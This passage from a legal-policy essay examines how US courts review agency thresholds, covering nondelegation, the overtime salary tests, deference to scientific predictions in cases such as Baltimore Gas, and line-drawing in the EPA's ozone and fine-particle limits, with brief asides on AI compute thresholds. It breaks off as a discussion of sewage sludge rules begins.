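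### How much harm is too much

The benzene case might suggest that Congress itself must say what level of risk justifies a rule, and Justice Rehnquist came close to that view. He voted to strike down the 1 ppm limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally handed the hard choice to OSHA. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give its legislative power to an agency, so a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions.

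Industry groups used this doctrine against the Environmental Protection Agency's 1997 limits for ozone and fine particles. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. The agency had found no level at which ozone was known to be harmless, so it could not defend its limit of 0.08 ppm as the point where harm stopped. The appeals court in Washington held that the agency had no principle for choosing that limit. The court said the agency's reasoning would have allowed any limit from zero to just below the levels of London's killer fog.

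In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress does not have to supply an exact criterion for how much harm is too much. He read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. The Court held that this was enough guidance, even though the agency would have to use judgment to choose a limit in parts per million. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, so an air standard that affects the whole economy needs more than the definition of a minor technical term.

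*Whitman* and the benzene case are compatible. Congress can let the agency decide what level of harm is acceptable, but the agency must first make any finding the statute requires. The statute also determines what the agency may consider when setting the number. In *Whitman*, the Court held that the agency could not consider compliance costs when setting air standards, because the Clean Air Act did not allow it. An agency that openly relaxed an air limit to save industry money would therefore lose in court, even if the compromise were sensible.

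*Legal Considerations* noted that the Supreme Court might tighten the nondelegation doctrine. The Court had a chance to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the charges that telephone companies pay towards subsidized service. The challengers argued that Congress should have put a numerical cap on the charges. The Court disagreed by six to three and kept the "intelligible principle" test. For now, a statute that tells an agency to set a threshold and gives it a reasonably clear purpose is unlikely to fail on this ground.

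### When a proxy replaces the statute's own test

Agencies often use a measure that the statute does not mention. Federal law generally requires employers to pay extra for overtime, but it exempts anyone who works in a "bona fide executive, administrative, or professional capacity". Congress told the Secretary of Labor to define and delimit those terms. Since 1938 the Department of Labor has usually required exempt workers to earn at least a minimum salary and perform the right kind of duties. A low salary suggests that someone with the title of manager does little managing, and an inspector can check a salary far more easily than how someone spends the day.

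The department's last three increases have all ended up in court:

| Year of rule | Minimum weekly salary | Workers losing the exemption (department's estimate) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $913, up from $455 | 4.2 million | Struck down in 2017 |
| 2019 | $684, up from $455 | 1.2 million | Upheld in 2024 |
| 2024 | $844 from July 2024, then $1,128 from January 2025 | About 4 million | Struck down in November 2024 |

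Robert Mayfield, who runs 13 fast-food restaurants in Austin, challenged the 2019 rule. He preferred to pay his best managers large bonuses, and said the minimum salary left him too little money to do so. He argued that the department could not use salary at all, because the exemption refers only to the work people do. He did not object to the $684 figure.

The federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected his argument. Elrod (2024), in *Mayfield v. United States Department of Labor*, found that Congress had expressly delegated the definition, so she only had to decide whether that power covered a salary test. She noted that a definition can combine different kinds of characteristics, as "bachelor" combines being unmarried with being a man. The word "executive" also suggests a certain status, and salary is a reasonable proxy for it.

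Elrod also considered the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs especially clear authority from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political significance. She put the rule's first-year impact at about $472 million, compared with hundreds of billions in recent Supreme Court cases. The department had also claimed the power for more than 80 years. A costly threshold based on a new reading of an old statute would be more vulnerable under the doctrine.

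She then wrote that if a proxy "frequently yields different results" from the characteristic that Congress chose, the agency is replacing the statute's terms instead of defining them. She added that a characteristic with no rational connection to the statute would also raise serious questions.

Two months later, Judge Sean Jordan applied that limit in *Texas v. Department of Labor*. Texas and several business groups had challenged the 2024 rule, which raised the minimum salary in two steps. Jordan ruled that the new minimums would deny the exemption to millions of people because of their pay, even though their duties qualified them for it. This would in effect make salary decisive, when Congress had made the exemption depend on the job. He struck the rule down nationwide, including the $844 minimum that had applied since July. A judge in the same federal district had rejected the $913 minimum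 for much the same reason in 2017.

The ruling on $1,128 follows fairly naturally from *Mayfield*, but the ruling on $844 is harder to justify. The department calculated $844 by applying its 2019 method to newer wage data. If $684 was a fair screen for executive duties in 2019, a figure updated only for wage growth should have been about as fair in 2024.

The department appealed, then asked the appeals court in 2025 to pause the case while the new administration reconsidered the rule. In the meantime, it returned to enforcing the $684 minimum. The same court refused to rehear *Mayfield* in February 2025, as Proskauer reported. That April, Mayfield's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation (2025) asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review.

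These cases show that an agency can have the power to use a measure and still lose because of the value it chose. If 100 people all do genuine executive work, a minimum salary that excludes five of them is a rough screen that the agency can defend as a convenience. A minimum that excludes 40 substantially changes who is exempt. Nobody has said how many mismatches between salary and duties are too many, and Elrod did not need to, because she thought the two were strongly linked.

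The limit matters only when Congress names one characteristic and the agency measures another. It would not restrict a statute that itself set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it could restrict an agency that Congress told to regulate "highly capable" models if the agency identified them by compute alone. The agency could reduce this risk by treating the threshold as a presumption and letting a developer prove that its model is not highly capable.

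## How far US courts defer to scientific predictions

An agency with the power to set a threshold usually needs a prediction to justify the number. For example, OSHA had to predict that fewer workers would develop leukemia at 1 ppm of benzene than at 10. Nobody can check such a prediction when the agency makes it, and a judge is unlikely to make a better one. US courts therefore defer, which means they give weight to the agency's judgment rather than substituting their own.

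Government lawyers often ask for more than ordinary deference by quoting *Baltimore Gas*, the 1983 nuclear waste case in which the Supreme Court told judges to be "most deferential" to predictions at the frontiers of science. That instruction covers at most part of an agency's decision to set a threshold, though an agency defending one would like it to cover the whole decision.

### Nuclear waste and the number zero

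The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions, including licences for nuclear reactors. In the early 1970s, opponents of new reactors argued that these effects included those of spent fuel, parts of which stay toxic for 600 years to millions of years. To avoid repeating the argument at every hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission wrote a general rule with a table of fixed values for licensing boards to use in assessing each reactor (Metzger 2005, *The Story of Vermont Yankee*).

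The Commission's Table S-3 listed the land, water and pollution involved in fuelling a typical reactor for a year. The disputed entry, which McChesney (1983) identifies in *Vermont Yankee Revisited*, covered buried waste. The Commission expected each reactor to produce waste with about 11 million curies of radioactivity a year, but assumed that all of it would stay in a sealed underground repository. It therefore put the release from buried waste at zero, and licensing boards could not revisit the question.

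The evidence for the first version, in 1974, was weak. No repository existed, and two years earlier the Commission had given up on a site in Lyons, Kansas, because old oil and gas holes and a nearby mine might have let the waste escape. The Commission relied mainly on one official's testimony, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, called "vague, but glowing". By 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over and was more candid. It conceded that water might enter a repository and dissolve the waste, but it thought it could probably find a site in bedded salt that would contain the waste, and it kept the assumption of zero release.

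The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the final rule, and in 1982 Judge David Bazelon of the D.C. Circuit struck down the zero-release assumption. He thought it was a "self-evident" error if treated as a finding of fact, because the Commission's own evidence showed substantial doubt about whether a repository would work. If the assumption was instead a device for simplifying hearings, he thought it unlawful because it kept a possible harm out of the licensing decision. The Commission had suggested that the fuel cycle's effects could tip a close decision against a reactor.

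In *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983), a unanimous Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit and upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that nuclear waste would release no radiation once sealed in a repository. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor first noted that the Commission was using the assumption to weigh the costs and benefits of individual reactors, not to choose a disposal method or approve a repository. Zero was also only one figure in a table that the Commission had designed to overstate environmental costs. For example, the table assumed that all the radioactive gas in the waste would escape before the repository was sealed. After making these two points, O'Connor added that the Commission was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be most deferential.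 The Commission had also disclosed the main uncertainties.

The point about overstated costs holds only if the overstatement is big enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of the table overstates a reactor's costs by 5 units, and that a repository has a 1% chance of failing at a cost of 300 units. The expected cost of failure is

0.01 × 300 = 3 units

If the Commission enters zero for this risk, its table is still 2 units too pessimistic overall. But if a failure would cost 3,000 units, the expected cost is 30, and the table is 25 units too optimistic.

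In an article from the same year, *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government*, Yellin objected that Table S-3 contained no estimate of leakage to include in such a sum. He also thought that a small release of gas before the repository closes was not comparable to a large release of plutonium thousands of years later, so overstating the gas did not make up for ignoring the plutonium. He criticized Bazelon too, for treating uncertainty as a cost in itself without saying how to convert one into the other.

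The assumption's limited purpose is a much better argument for upholding the rule. One reactor's waste is much like another's, so a board that rejected a reactor because of its waste would, as Yellin notes, in effect be rejecting all reactors. That is a question for national policy, and the Commission planned to examine storage more fully when it licensed a repository. The Court could have upheld the rule on this ground without the sentence about the frontiers of science. A threshold is usually harder to defend this way, because it is seldom a minor input to a later decision and the agency may have no cautious assumptions elsewhere to offset an optimistic one.

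Part of the Commission's prediction also had little to do with science. It depended on whether a community would accept a waste dump, and a nuclear regulator has no special ability to predict that, even if it knows a great deal about how salt holds waste. Elliott (2021) reports in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science* that nearly 40 years later there was still no permanent repository and the waste sat in pools at reactors around the country. He blames mainly local opposition.

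### Lead in petrol

The judges of the D.C. Circuit had already disagreed about how closely to examine an agency's science in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon after five years. The Clean Air Act let it control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

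Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also swallow lead in their food, and some children eat flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source makes no difference, so nobody could isolate the harm from lead in petrol. The EPA concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify the precise amount of airborne lead that would endanger health.

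The studies also conflicted. A survey of seven cities found no demonstrable association between lead in the air and lead in residents' blood, while other studies did find one. The court upheld the rule five to four. According to Yellin, the majority reasoned that when uncertainty is high, researchers are more likely to miss a real effect than to label a harmless substance toxic. The EPA could therefore reasonably prefer the studies that found an effect.

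In his dissent in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Malcolm Wilkey accused the EPA of relying on new studies, and on a reanalysis of the seven-city data, that the public had no real chance to criticize. At least 218 people and organizations had commented earlier, but the EPA received 24 submissions in the last 60 days, and Wilkey found only one that seriously addressed the new health evidence.

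Bazelon and his colleague Harold Leventhal both voted for the EPA but disagreed about what judges should do in such a case. Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to insist on good procedures, such as letting opponents question the agency's experts, so that mistakes would come out before the case reached a judge. Leventhal thought judges had to check the substance of the decision and should learn whatever science that required. According to the D.C. Bar, he wanted to make sure that agencies had reasoned their way to a decision instead of trading political favours or following their own biases. In a 1973 case about car exhausts, he had worked through the test results for catalytic converters in detail, over Bazelon's objections.

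Either approach can fail, because an agency can hold an excellent hearing and still reach a bad conclusion, and a judge can study the technology at length and still misunderstand it. The Supreme Court ended the procedural approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), an earlier round of the nuclear waste litigation, when it barred courts from demanding procedures that no statute requires. Metzger argues that this pushed judges towards close review of the substance, for which they were often ill-equipped. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Court told them to defer to agencies on the substance too.

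The judges' votes did not fully match their theories of deference. Bazelon, who distrusted judges' ability to assess science, rejected the Commission's figure of zero on its substance. Wilkey, who would have struck down the lead rule, dissented in the Commission's favour and accused his colleagues of protecting the public from the "perceived evils of the nuclear age". The judges' views of nuclear power and petrol may have influenced their votes as much as their views of deference did.

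### How often agencies win

*State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas* were decided within weeks of each other, and lawyers cite the first to argue for strict review and the second to argue for lenient review. Gersen and Vermeule (2016) argue in *Thin Rationality Review* that *Baltimore Gas* better describes what courts do. They counted every case since the 1982 term in which the Supreme Court decided whether an agency's action was arbitrary. They also discussed two earlier studies of other courts, one by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein and one by David Zaring.

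| Count | Cases | Agency's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gersen and Vermeule | 64 Supreme Court decisions | 92%, or about 88% if mixed losses count |
| Miles and Sunstein | 653 appeals court decisions from 1996 to 2006, of which 554 concerned the labour relations board and the rest the EPA | 64% overall, nearly 80% for the EPA |
| Zaring | Existing studies combined, plus new data on review of agencies' factual findings | About 70%, whatever the standard of review |

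Gersen and Vermeule also think courts are right to be lenient. Agencies have limited time, money and information, so they may have good reason to choose an option without proving that it beats every alternative. For example, an agency might know that a safe limit lies between 5 and 20 ppm, but need ten years to narrow the range. On this view, it can pick 10 ppm, explain that it cannot do better soon, and win in court. Experts may also know things they can't easily explain to a judge.

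Adler (2021) replies in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* that Supreme Court cases are unlikely to be typical of judicial review, because appeals courts hear most challenges. The government also chooses which of its defeats to take to the Supreme Court, and presumably picks its stronger cases. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge this problem and add that agencies prepare more carefully when they expect strict judges, so a high success rate for agencies could reflect strict review as easily as lenient review.

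The 64 cases are also weak evidence about how the Court treats science in particular. They range from immigration to broadcasting, and only six involved the EPA. Since the count ended, the Court has faulted the government's reasoning in some prominent cases, including those over the government's attempt to end protection from deportation for people brought to the country as children (2020) and the EPA's plan to reduce ozone that drifts across state lines (2024).

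Zaring's result poses the biggest problem for anyone who relies on the "most deferential" sentence. If agencies win about 70% of the time under every standard, an especially deferential one might add very little. But challengers can see the standard before they sue. If they bring only their strongest cases when they expect deferential review, agencies' win rates could be similar across standards even though the standard matters a great deal.

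### A remark that became a doctrine

Elliott, a law professor who once clerked for Bazelon, thinks the sentence in *Baltimore Gas* was a passing remark, unnecessary to the result, and that lower courts were wrong to turn it into a rule. Three years earlier, in the benzene case, Justice Stevens had said that the ordinary standard of review gave OSHA some leeway at the frontiers of science. Nothing in *Baltimore Gas* suggests that the Court meant to replace that approach, and no court has explained how "most deferential" review differs from deferential review.

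Elliott's best example is *Hayward v. Department of Labor* (2008). A man had died of cancer after exposure to radiation at a federal nuclear facility, and his widow claimed compensation. She had to show that the radiation had more likely than not caused his cancer. She argued that the cancer was so rare that hardly anything else could explain it, but the government had refused to take the rarity into account. An appeals court in New Orleans upheld the refusal by citing *Baltimore Gas* and, according to Elliott, did not analyse her argument. But the government was deciding the cause of one past illness, partly on the basis of a computer program's estimate, rather than making a prediction.

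Elliott calls this "no look" review. He would have judges confirm that the agency considered the issue in depth, explained its reasoning, and reached a conclusion with at least modest support in existing science. The agency should also have recorded the scientific basis for its decision so that others can reconsider it if the science changes. Judges can check all of this without deciding which scientist is right. He also thinks judges should review decisions more closely when the science is unsettled, because those decisions depend more on policy.

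One objection to closer review is that judges may make more mistakes, on the questions where their training helps least. Gersen and Vermeule's point about knowledge that experts cannot easily explain is strongest on those questions. But it doesn't justify *Hayward*, because a judge needs no special training to notice that an agency has ignored an argument.

Courts may be less passive than Elliott suggests. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher et al., 2015) says the belief that judges are most deferential on science was "crumbling" as scholars examined the cases more closely. *Hayward* may therefore not be typical of how courts treat science.

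### Policy presented as science

If judges defer more to science than to policy, agencies have a reason to describe their policy choices as science. Elliott makes this criticism and credits it to Wendy Wagner, a law professor who also co-wrote the Fisher article. An agency that chose 20 ppm to save industry money would do better in court by saying that its experts had found 20 ppm safe. The public would then argue about toxicology, even though the real disagreement was about money.

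Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, published shortly before the Supreme Court decided that case, explains why agencies can disguise policy choices as science. Judges use "expertise" to mean at least three things, which they often blend: familiarity with a statute the agency helped implement, experience in making policy, and scientific or technical competence. In 2011, writing under the name Meazell, she argued against what she called super-deference to science. She thought judges could do more good by translating an agency's technical reasoning into terms that Congress and the public could follow.

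An agency could reduce the problem by publishing its science separately from its policy choices, and stating how uncertain the science is and how much each choice affects the result. But Yellin shows that the separation cannot be complete. Suppose scientists test whether 10 ppm of benzene increases the risk of leukemia. They could raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and with a fixed amount of data, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. Statisticians can calculate this trade-off, but how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed danger is a policy choice.

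In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), an appeals court considered asbestos-like fibres in the water supply of Duluth, Minnesota, which had presumably come from a mining company's waste. The court found no scientific or medical basis for concluding that residents were suffering extra cancers, but still held that the fibres raised a "reasonable medical concern" and should be removed. It accepted the reasoning of the trial court's medical expert, who had said that scientific proof usually requires 95% to 99% confidence, while doctors act on less. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different standards of proof, and the choice of standard depends on the consequences of a mistake.

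Adler's main objection to extra deference concerns constitutional rights. When the government restricts a fundamental right or classifies people by a characteristic such as race, courts apply heightened scrutiny, which is much stricter than rational-basis review. He argues that judges should not simply accept an agency's scientific claims in such cases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, officials limited religious services when they knew little about how the virus spread. Congress can decide how much deference an agency deserves under a statute, but it cannot relax the Constitution's limits. Adler also worries that agencies focus too narrowly on their own missions, since a health agency's job is to prevent disease rather than to protect worship.

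The science of a virus is as hard for judges to understand when a church sues as in any other case. This could be a reason to defer to the government, but it may instead be a reason to require better evidence before the government restricts a right. Few thresholds raise this problem. A benzene limit does not, but an AI threshold might if it triggered a duty to publish safety reports and a court treated the duty as compelled speech.

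### The law since *Loper Bright*

*Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes but left deference on facts in place, because the APA requires it. The Supreme Court also said that agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. That reasoning doesn't extend to scientific questions such as leukemia risk, where agencies do have special competence.

The Court cited *Baltimore Gas* in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) for the rule that judges must be most deferential to an agency's predictive and scientific judgments. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after preparing an environmental report of about 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the board for paying too little attention to the extra drilling and refining that the railway might bring. All eight justices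 who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that NEPA did not require the board to assess the effects of those separate projects. He also told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how far and how deeply to study a project's effects.

*Seven County* makes it harder for Elliott to call the sentence a passing remark. But like *Baltimore Gas*, it was a NEPA case, and NEPA only requires agencies to study environmental effects, without telling them what to decide. A statute that requires a finding of significant risk, as OSHA's does, gives a court more to check. Still, Kavanaugh referred to scientific judgments broadly enough that agencies will quote him in other cases.

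In *New Mexico Cattle Growers' Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025), the D.C. Circuit gave the Service ordinary deference in a dispute between scientists. Federal law protects the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird, only if it is a valid subspecies. One test is whether its traits change abruptly at a geographic boundary or blend gradually into those of its neighbours. Two biologists reanalysed the existing data; Robert Zink found gradual change, and Tad Theimer found a break. The Service preferred Theimer's work. It explained in a 91-page report that Zink had graphed the genetic data incorrectly and that Theimer had used methods better suited to finding such a boundary.

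The ranchers argued that a test whose results depend on the data a scientist includes is inherently arbitrary. Judge Cornelia Pillard, writing for a unanimous panel, answered that this is true of every empirical study, but that agencies still may not rely on "shoddy studies". The Service had to explain which studies were best, and it had done so point by point. Pillard cited *Loper Bright* for the principle that much APA review is deferential and applied the test from *State Farm*. She did not cite *Baltimore Gas*. The Service won comfortably without the extra deference that case provides, which suggests that an agency with a careful explanation rarely needs it.

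Some critics doubt that courts should defer even this much. Elliott compares deference on science with other forms of deference that were already under attack in 2021. In his view, a court that automatically accepts the government's version of the facts gives up part of its judicial power and favours one side. Ordinary deference on facts is fairly safe from this argument because the APA provides for it. The additional deference for science is more vulnerable because the APA does not mention the frontiers of science. A Court that follows the statute's text as closely as it did in *Loper Bright* could decide that ordinary deference is enough, although *Seven County* suggests that it will not do so soon.

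People who usually support regulation now have their own reasons to doubt that courts should defer to agencies. In August 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The Harvard paper *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* notes that the proposal relied partly on work by a handful of scientists whom the Secretary of Energy had chosen to critique mainstream climate science. If expertise is the reason for deference, a court should check whether the agency used any expertise. Elliott's requirement of modest support in existing science would let a judge do that without studying climate science in depth.

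### Which parts of a threshold are predictions

No court has laid down a formal test for separating the scientific parts of a threshold decision from the rest. A workable one is to ask, at each step, what would prove the agency wrong:

- Later observations could prove a scientific prediction wrong, even if nobody changed their mind about how much harm to accept.
- Existing records or measurements could disprove a finding of fact.
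- The words of the statute could show that the agency misread the law.
- No observation could settle a policy choice, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much risk or cost is acceptable.

Applied to the EPA's limit on lead in petrol, the test gives these results:

| Step in the decision | Kind of judgment | Review today |
|---|---|---|
| "Will endanger" includes a significant risk of harm | Law | No deference |
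| Cars produce about 90% of the lead in the air | Fact | Ordinary deference |
| Less lead in petrol will mean less lead in children's blood | Scientific prediction | The strongest case for extra deference |
| A false alarm is better than a missed danger | Policy | Ordinary deference, if the statute allows the choice and the agency explains it |
| The limit should be 0.5 grams per gallon, not 0.6 | Mostly policy | The same |

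The law in the first row has changed since 1976, when the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". A court would now decide the phrase's meaning for itself. It would probably reach the same answer, since the 1976 judges also thought that "endanger" plainly means something less than actual harm.

The issues in *Baltimore Gas* divide in the same way. Whether salt will contain waste for thousands of years is a scientific prediction, but whether licensing boards may treat a small risk as zero is partly a question about NEPA and partly a choice about how to run hearings. O'Connor's "most deferential" sentence applies only to the prediction, so she needed her other reasons for the rest.

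Some steps in setting a threshold will be hard to classify as science or policy. If the data show a sharp break, as Theimer's did for the flycatcher, scientists can locate it, and an agency that puts its threshold there can fairly claim deference for that choice. If the risk rises smoothly, as it does with the weight of a drone, scientists can estimate how fast it rises but cannot say where the threshold should be. The EPA admitted that it could not identify the precise amount of airborne lead that endangers health. It could still defend its limit of 0.5 grams per gallon, but it had to explain why it chose that number.

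## Explaining why this number and not another

US courts ask an agency to choose a value within the range that the evidence can support, and to explain why it chose that value. When the EPA limited lead in petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon, for example, it did not have to prove that 0.5 was better than 0.45 or 0.55. A challenge fails if it shows only that another value would also have been reasonable.

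Agencies still lose some of these cases. The D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to national air standards, upheld an annual limit of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre (µg/m³) in 2002. It rejected the same limit in 2009 because the EPA had not properly addressed studies published in between.

### The line-drawing doctrine

Lawyers call the choice of a cutoff "line-drawing", and the D.C. Circuit's *Natl Assn St Util v. FCC* (2004) shows how lightly judges usually review it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, had raised the cap on the monthly charge for a household line from $5.00 to $6.50. People who made many long-distance calls had been subsidizing everyone else's lines, and the FCC wanted customers to pay more of the cost of their own. But Congress had told it to keep phone service affordable.

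State consumer advocates objected that their own study found about 70% of lines cost $5.00 or less to provide. The FCC answered that the other 30%, or 33 million lines, was a "substantial" number. The advocates said that judging whether 33 million is substantial takes no expertise, so the FCC deserved no deference. Judge Douglas Ginsburg disagreed, writing that an agency is entitled to substantial deference when it "must draw numerical lines in order to balance two congressional policies" that it cannot fully achieve together.

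Ginsburg relied on earlier cases about the FCC. In *Home Box Office* (1977), which *Cassell* (1998) repeated, the court said it would generally not review a line unless the challenger showed it was "patently unreasonable, having no relationship to the underlying regulatory problem". In *Sinclair* (2002), the court applied this standard to a rule that let a company own two television stations in a local market only if eight independent "voices" remained. The judges deferred to the FCC's choice of eight as line-drawing, but they sent the rule back because the FCC had counted only television stations as voices, although it also counted newspapers and radio under a related rule.

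Without some doctrine of this kind, hardly any number could survive. If a court struck down a limit of 10 because 9 was just as reasonable, the next challenger could attack 9 because 10 was. But the doctrine protects only a choice within a reasonable range, and the agency must first show that its number belongs there. The D.C. Circuit has reviewed these six numbers closely enough to show what that takes:

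| Threshold | Value | Other values in play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1997) | 0.08 ppm | 0.07 and 0.09 ppm | Upheld in 2002 |
| Fine particles, annual average (1997) | 15 µg/m³ | 12 to 20 µg/m³ | Upheld in 2002 |
| Fine particles, annual average (kept in 2006) | 15 µg/m³ | 12 to 14 µg/m³ | Sent back in 2009 |
| Ozone (2008) | 0.075 ppm | 0.060 to 0.070 ppm, or the existing 0.08 | Upheld in 2013 |
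| Chromium and selenium in "clean" sewage sludge (1993) | The level that 99% of existing sludge met | Higher limits based on risk | Sent back in 1994 |
| One cable company's share of subscribers (2008) | 30% | 60%, or no cap | Struck down in 2009 |

### The lowest level anyone had tested

Ozone forms when other pollutants react in sunlight, and it irritates the lungs. In 1997 the EPA replaced its ozone limit of 0.12 ppm, averaged over one hour, with one of 0.08 ppm, averaged over eight hours. Because there was no known safe level, the agency compared 0.08 with 0.07 and 0.09.

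The case against 0.09 was fairly strong. The EPA estimated that 40% to 65% more children who spent time outdoors would suffer reduced lung function and painful breathing at 0.09 than at 0.08. Its reasons for not going down to 0.07 were that none of its scientific advisers had supported a limit below 0.08, the best-established effects at low levels were temporary, and natural ozone occasionally came close to 0.07 in some places.

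Business groups attacked all three reasons. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), Judge David Tatel conceded that their criticisms had "some force". For example, natural levels of ozone do not point to any particular limit. But he found the most convincing reason for stopping at 0.08 ppm was that no clinical study had tested people at lower levels. In his view, the EPA could reasonably conclude that the data supported a limit below 0.09 but did not yet justify one below 0.08.

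This reason concerns which levels scientists had tested rather than what ozone does to people, so it could justify 0.08 only until somebody tested a lower level.

### Between 0.08 and 0.06

William Adams published studies in 2002 and 2006 that each exposed 30 volunteers to several concentrations of ozone, including 0.08 and 0.06 ppm but nothing in between. In 2008 the EPA lowered the ozone limit to 0.075 ppm.

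Mississippi and several industry groups sued because they thought 0.075 was too strict, while other states and health groups sued because they thought it was too lax. In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit compared the EPA's position to that of Goldilocks, but said it could not demand that the agency get things "just right".

Mississippi argued that if the 1997 standard of 0.08 was exactly as strict as the Clean Air Act required, the EPA could justify 0.075 only by showing what had changed. The court replied that this argument assumes a scientific certainty that nobody has. The EPA could change its mind about acceptable risk or correct an old mistake, so it had to defend only the new number. In any case, the EPA had explained what was new, including the clinical studies at and below 0.08.

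The health groups had better evidence. At 0.06 ppm, a few of Adams's volunteers lost at least 10% of their lung function, which the EPA considers harmful to people with asthma. The EPA replied that there were never more than six such people, too few to generalize to the whole country. One of its advisers had called the number of data points "pitiful", and another thought the changes might be normal variation. Adams said that the average effect at 0.06 was not statistically significant. The EPA reanalysed his data and found that it was significant, but declined to set a limit on that basis.

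The EPA explained that going below 0.075 would bring significant benefits only if the risk continued well below the levels at which the clinical evidence was firm and ozone really caused the illnesses that population studies had linked to low concentrations. The agency was "not prepared to make these assumptions", and the court did not find this refusal arbitrary.

This explains why the EPA chose a limit between 0.08 and 0.06, but hardly why it chose 0.075. The agency said the limit had to be "appreciably below" 0.08, which is also true of 0.072. The D.C. Circuit answered that the challengers had given it no reason to doubt that 0.075 was appreciably lower. The evidence was firm at 0.08 and weak at 0.06, with no clinical tests in between, and the court let the agency choose a point in that range.

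The EPA also had to explain why it had overruled its advisers. All 23 scientists on the ozone panel had recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070, and the Clean Air Act requires the agency to give reasons for departing from such advice. The court said that if the EPA disputes the panel's science, it must give a sound scientific reason, and if it accepts the science but would tolerate more risk, it must explain that policy. The EPA said that the panel's recommendation seemed to mix science and policy, and the agency's own explanation rested mostly on policy. Advisers who want to constrain an agency should therefore say which parts of their advice are scientific findings. The EPA lowered the limit to 0.070 in 2015.

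### Fifteen micrograms, twice

Fine particles, which come from engines, power plants and wood fires, are associated with early death. When the EPA first set an annual limit for them in 1997, it considered values from 12 to 20 µg/m³. The studies that found statistically significant harm came from places with annual averages between 16 and 21. The EPA gave those studies the most weight and chose 15, just below that range. Some less conclusive studies came from places with averages as low as 11, but the EPA considered the evidence at such levels highly uncertain.

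In 2002 the D.C. Circuit said that the studies did not make an annual limit of 15 µg/m³ necessary, but that nothing made it unreasonable either. The court was equally deferential to the accompanying daily limit of 65 µg/m³, which could be exceeded on about seven days a year. Judge Tatel found no basis for questioning the choice of seven days rather than four or ten. He found that the EPA's reasons for having a daily limit at all did not fit together very well, so he assembled a better explanation from other parts of its decision.

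In 2006 the EPA lowered the daily limit to 35 but kept the annual limit at 15, which was still well below the averages of about 18 in two large studies of long-term exposure. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit again approved setting the limit below the study averages. But by then there was more evidence from places where the air already met the annual limit, and the court found that the EPA had mishandled two parts of that evidence.

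The first concerned short exposures. Studies of eight Canadian cities, of Phoenix and of Santa Clara County in California had found harm from brief exposures in places with annual averages below 15 µg/m³. The advisers cited these studies when they recommended an annual limit of 13 or 14. The EPA did not dispute the findings, but said studies of short exposures should inform the daily limit instead. It had used such studies to set the annual limit in 1997 and did not adequately explain why it had stopped. The daily limit also left a gap, because a city whose air ranged from 8 to 30 µg/m³ and averaged 14 would meet both limits even though its residents might be breathing harmful air on many days.

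The second concerned children. A study in Southern California had linked fine particles to slower growth in children's lungs, and the EPA's staff thought it pointed to a limit of 13 if the agency gave it real weight. The EPA set the study aside because it covered one region and no other study had measured lung growth over time. A study of 24 cities had also found weaker lungs in children exposed to the same pollution, but it measured the children once instead of following them, and the EPA treated that difference as decisive. In its scientific review, the agency had treated the two studies together as evidence of a serious problem. The judges concluded that the EPA had "too hastily discounted" them.

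The court let the EPA disregard the most alarming figure in the case, a risk assessment's prediction of 3,700 premature deaths in nine cities under the EPA's limits. An annual limit of 12 might have prevented about 80% of these deaths, or roughly 3,000. But the EPA had explained why it doubted the assessment. The underlying studies did not settle whether the particles stopped being harmful below some level, so the assessment was bound to predict that every reduction would save lives. The EPA could therefore reject an estimate of thousands of deaths for stated reasons, but it could not dismiss a few studies without good reasons.

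The court left the limit of 15 in force while the EPA reconsidered it. The agency lowered it to 12 at the end of 2012.

### A percentile is not a risk

The EPA's rules for sewage sludge show a different way a threshold can fail. Treatment plants sell or give away sludge as fertilizer, but it can contain toxic metals. Congress told the EPA to set limits that would protect people and the environment from "reasonably anticipated adverse effects".

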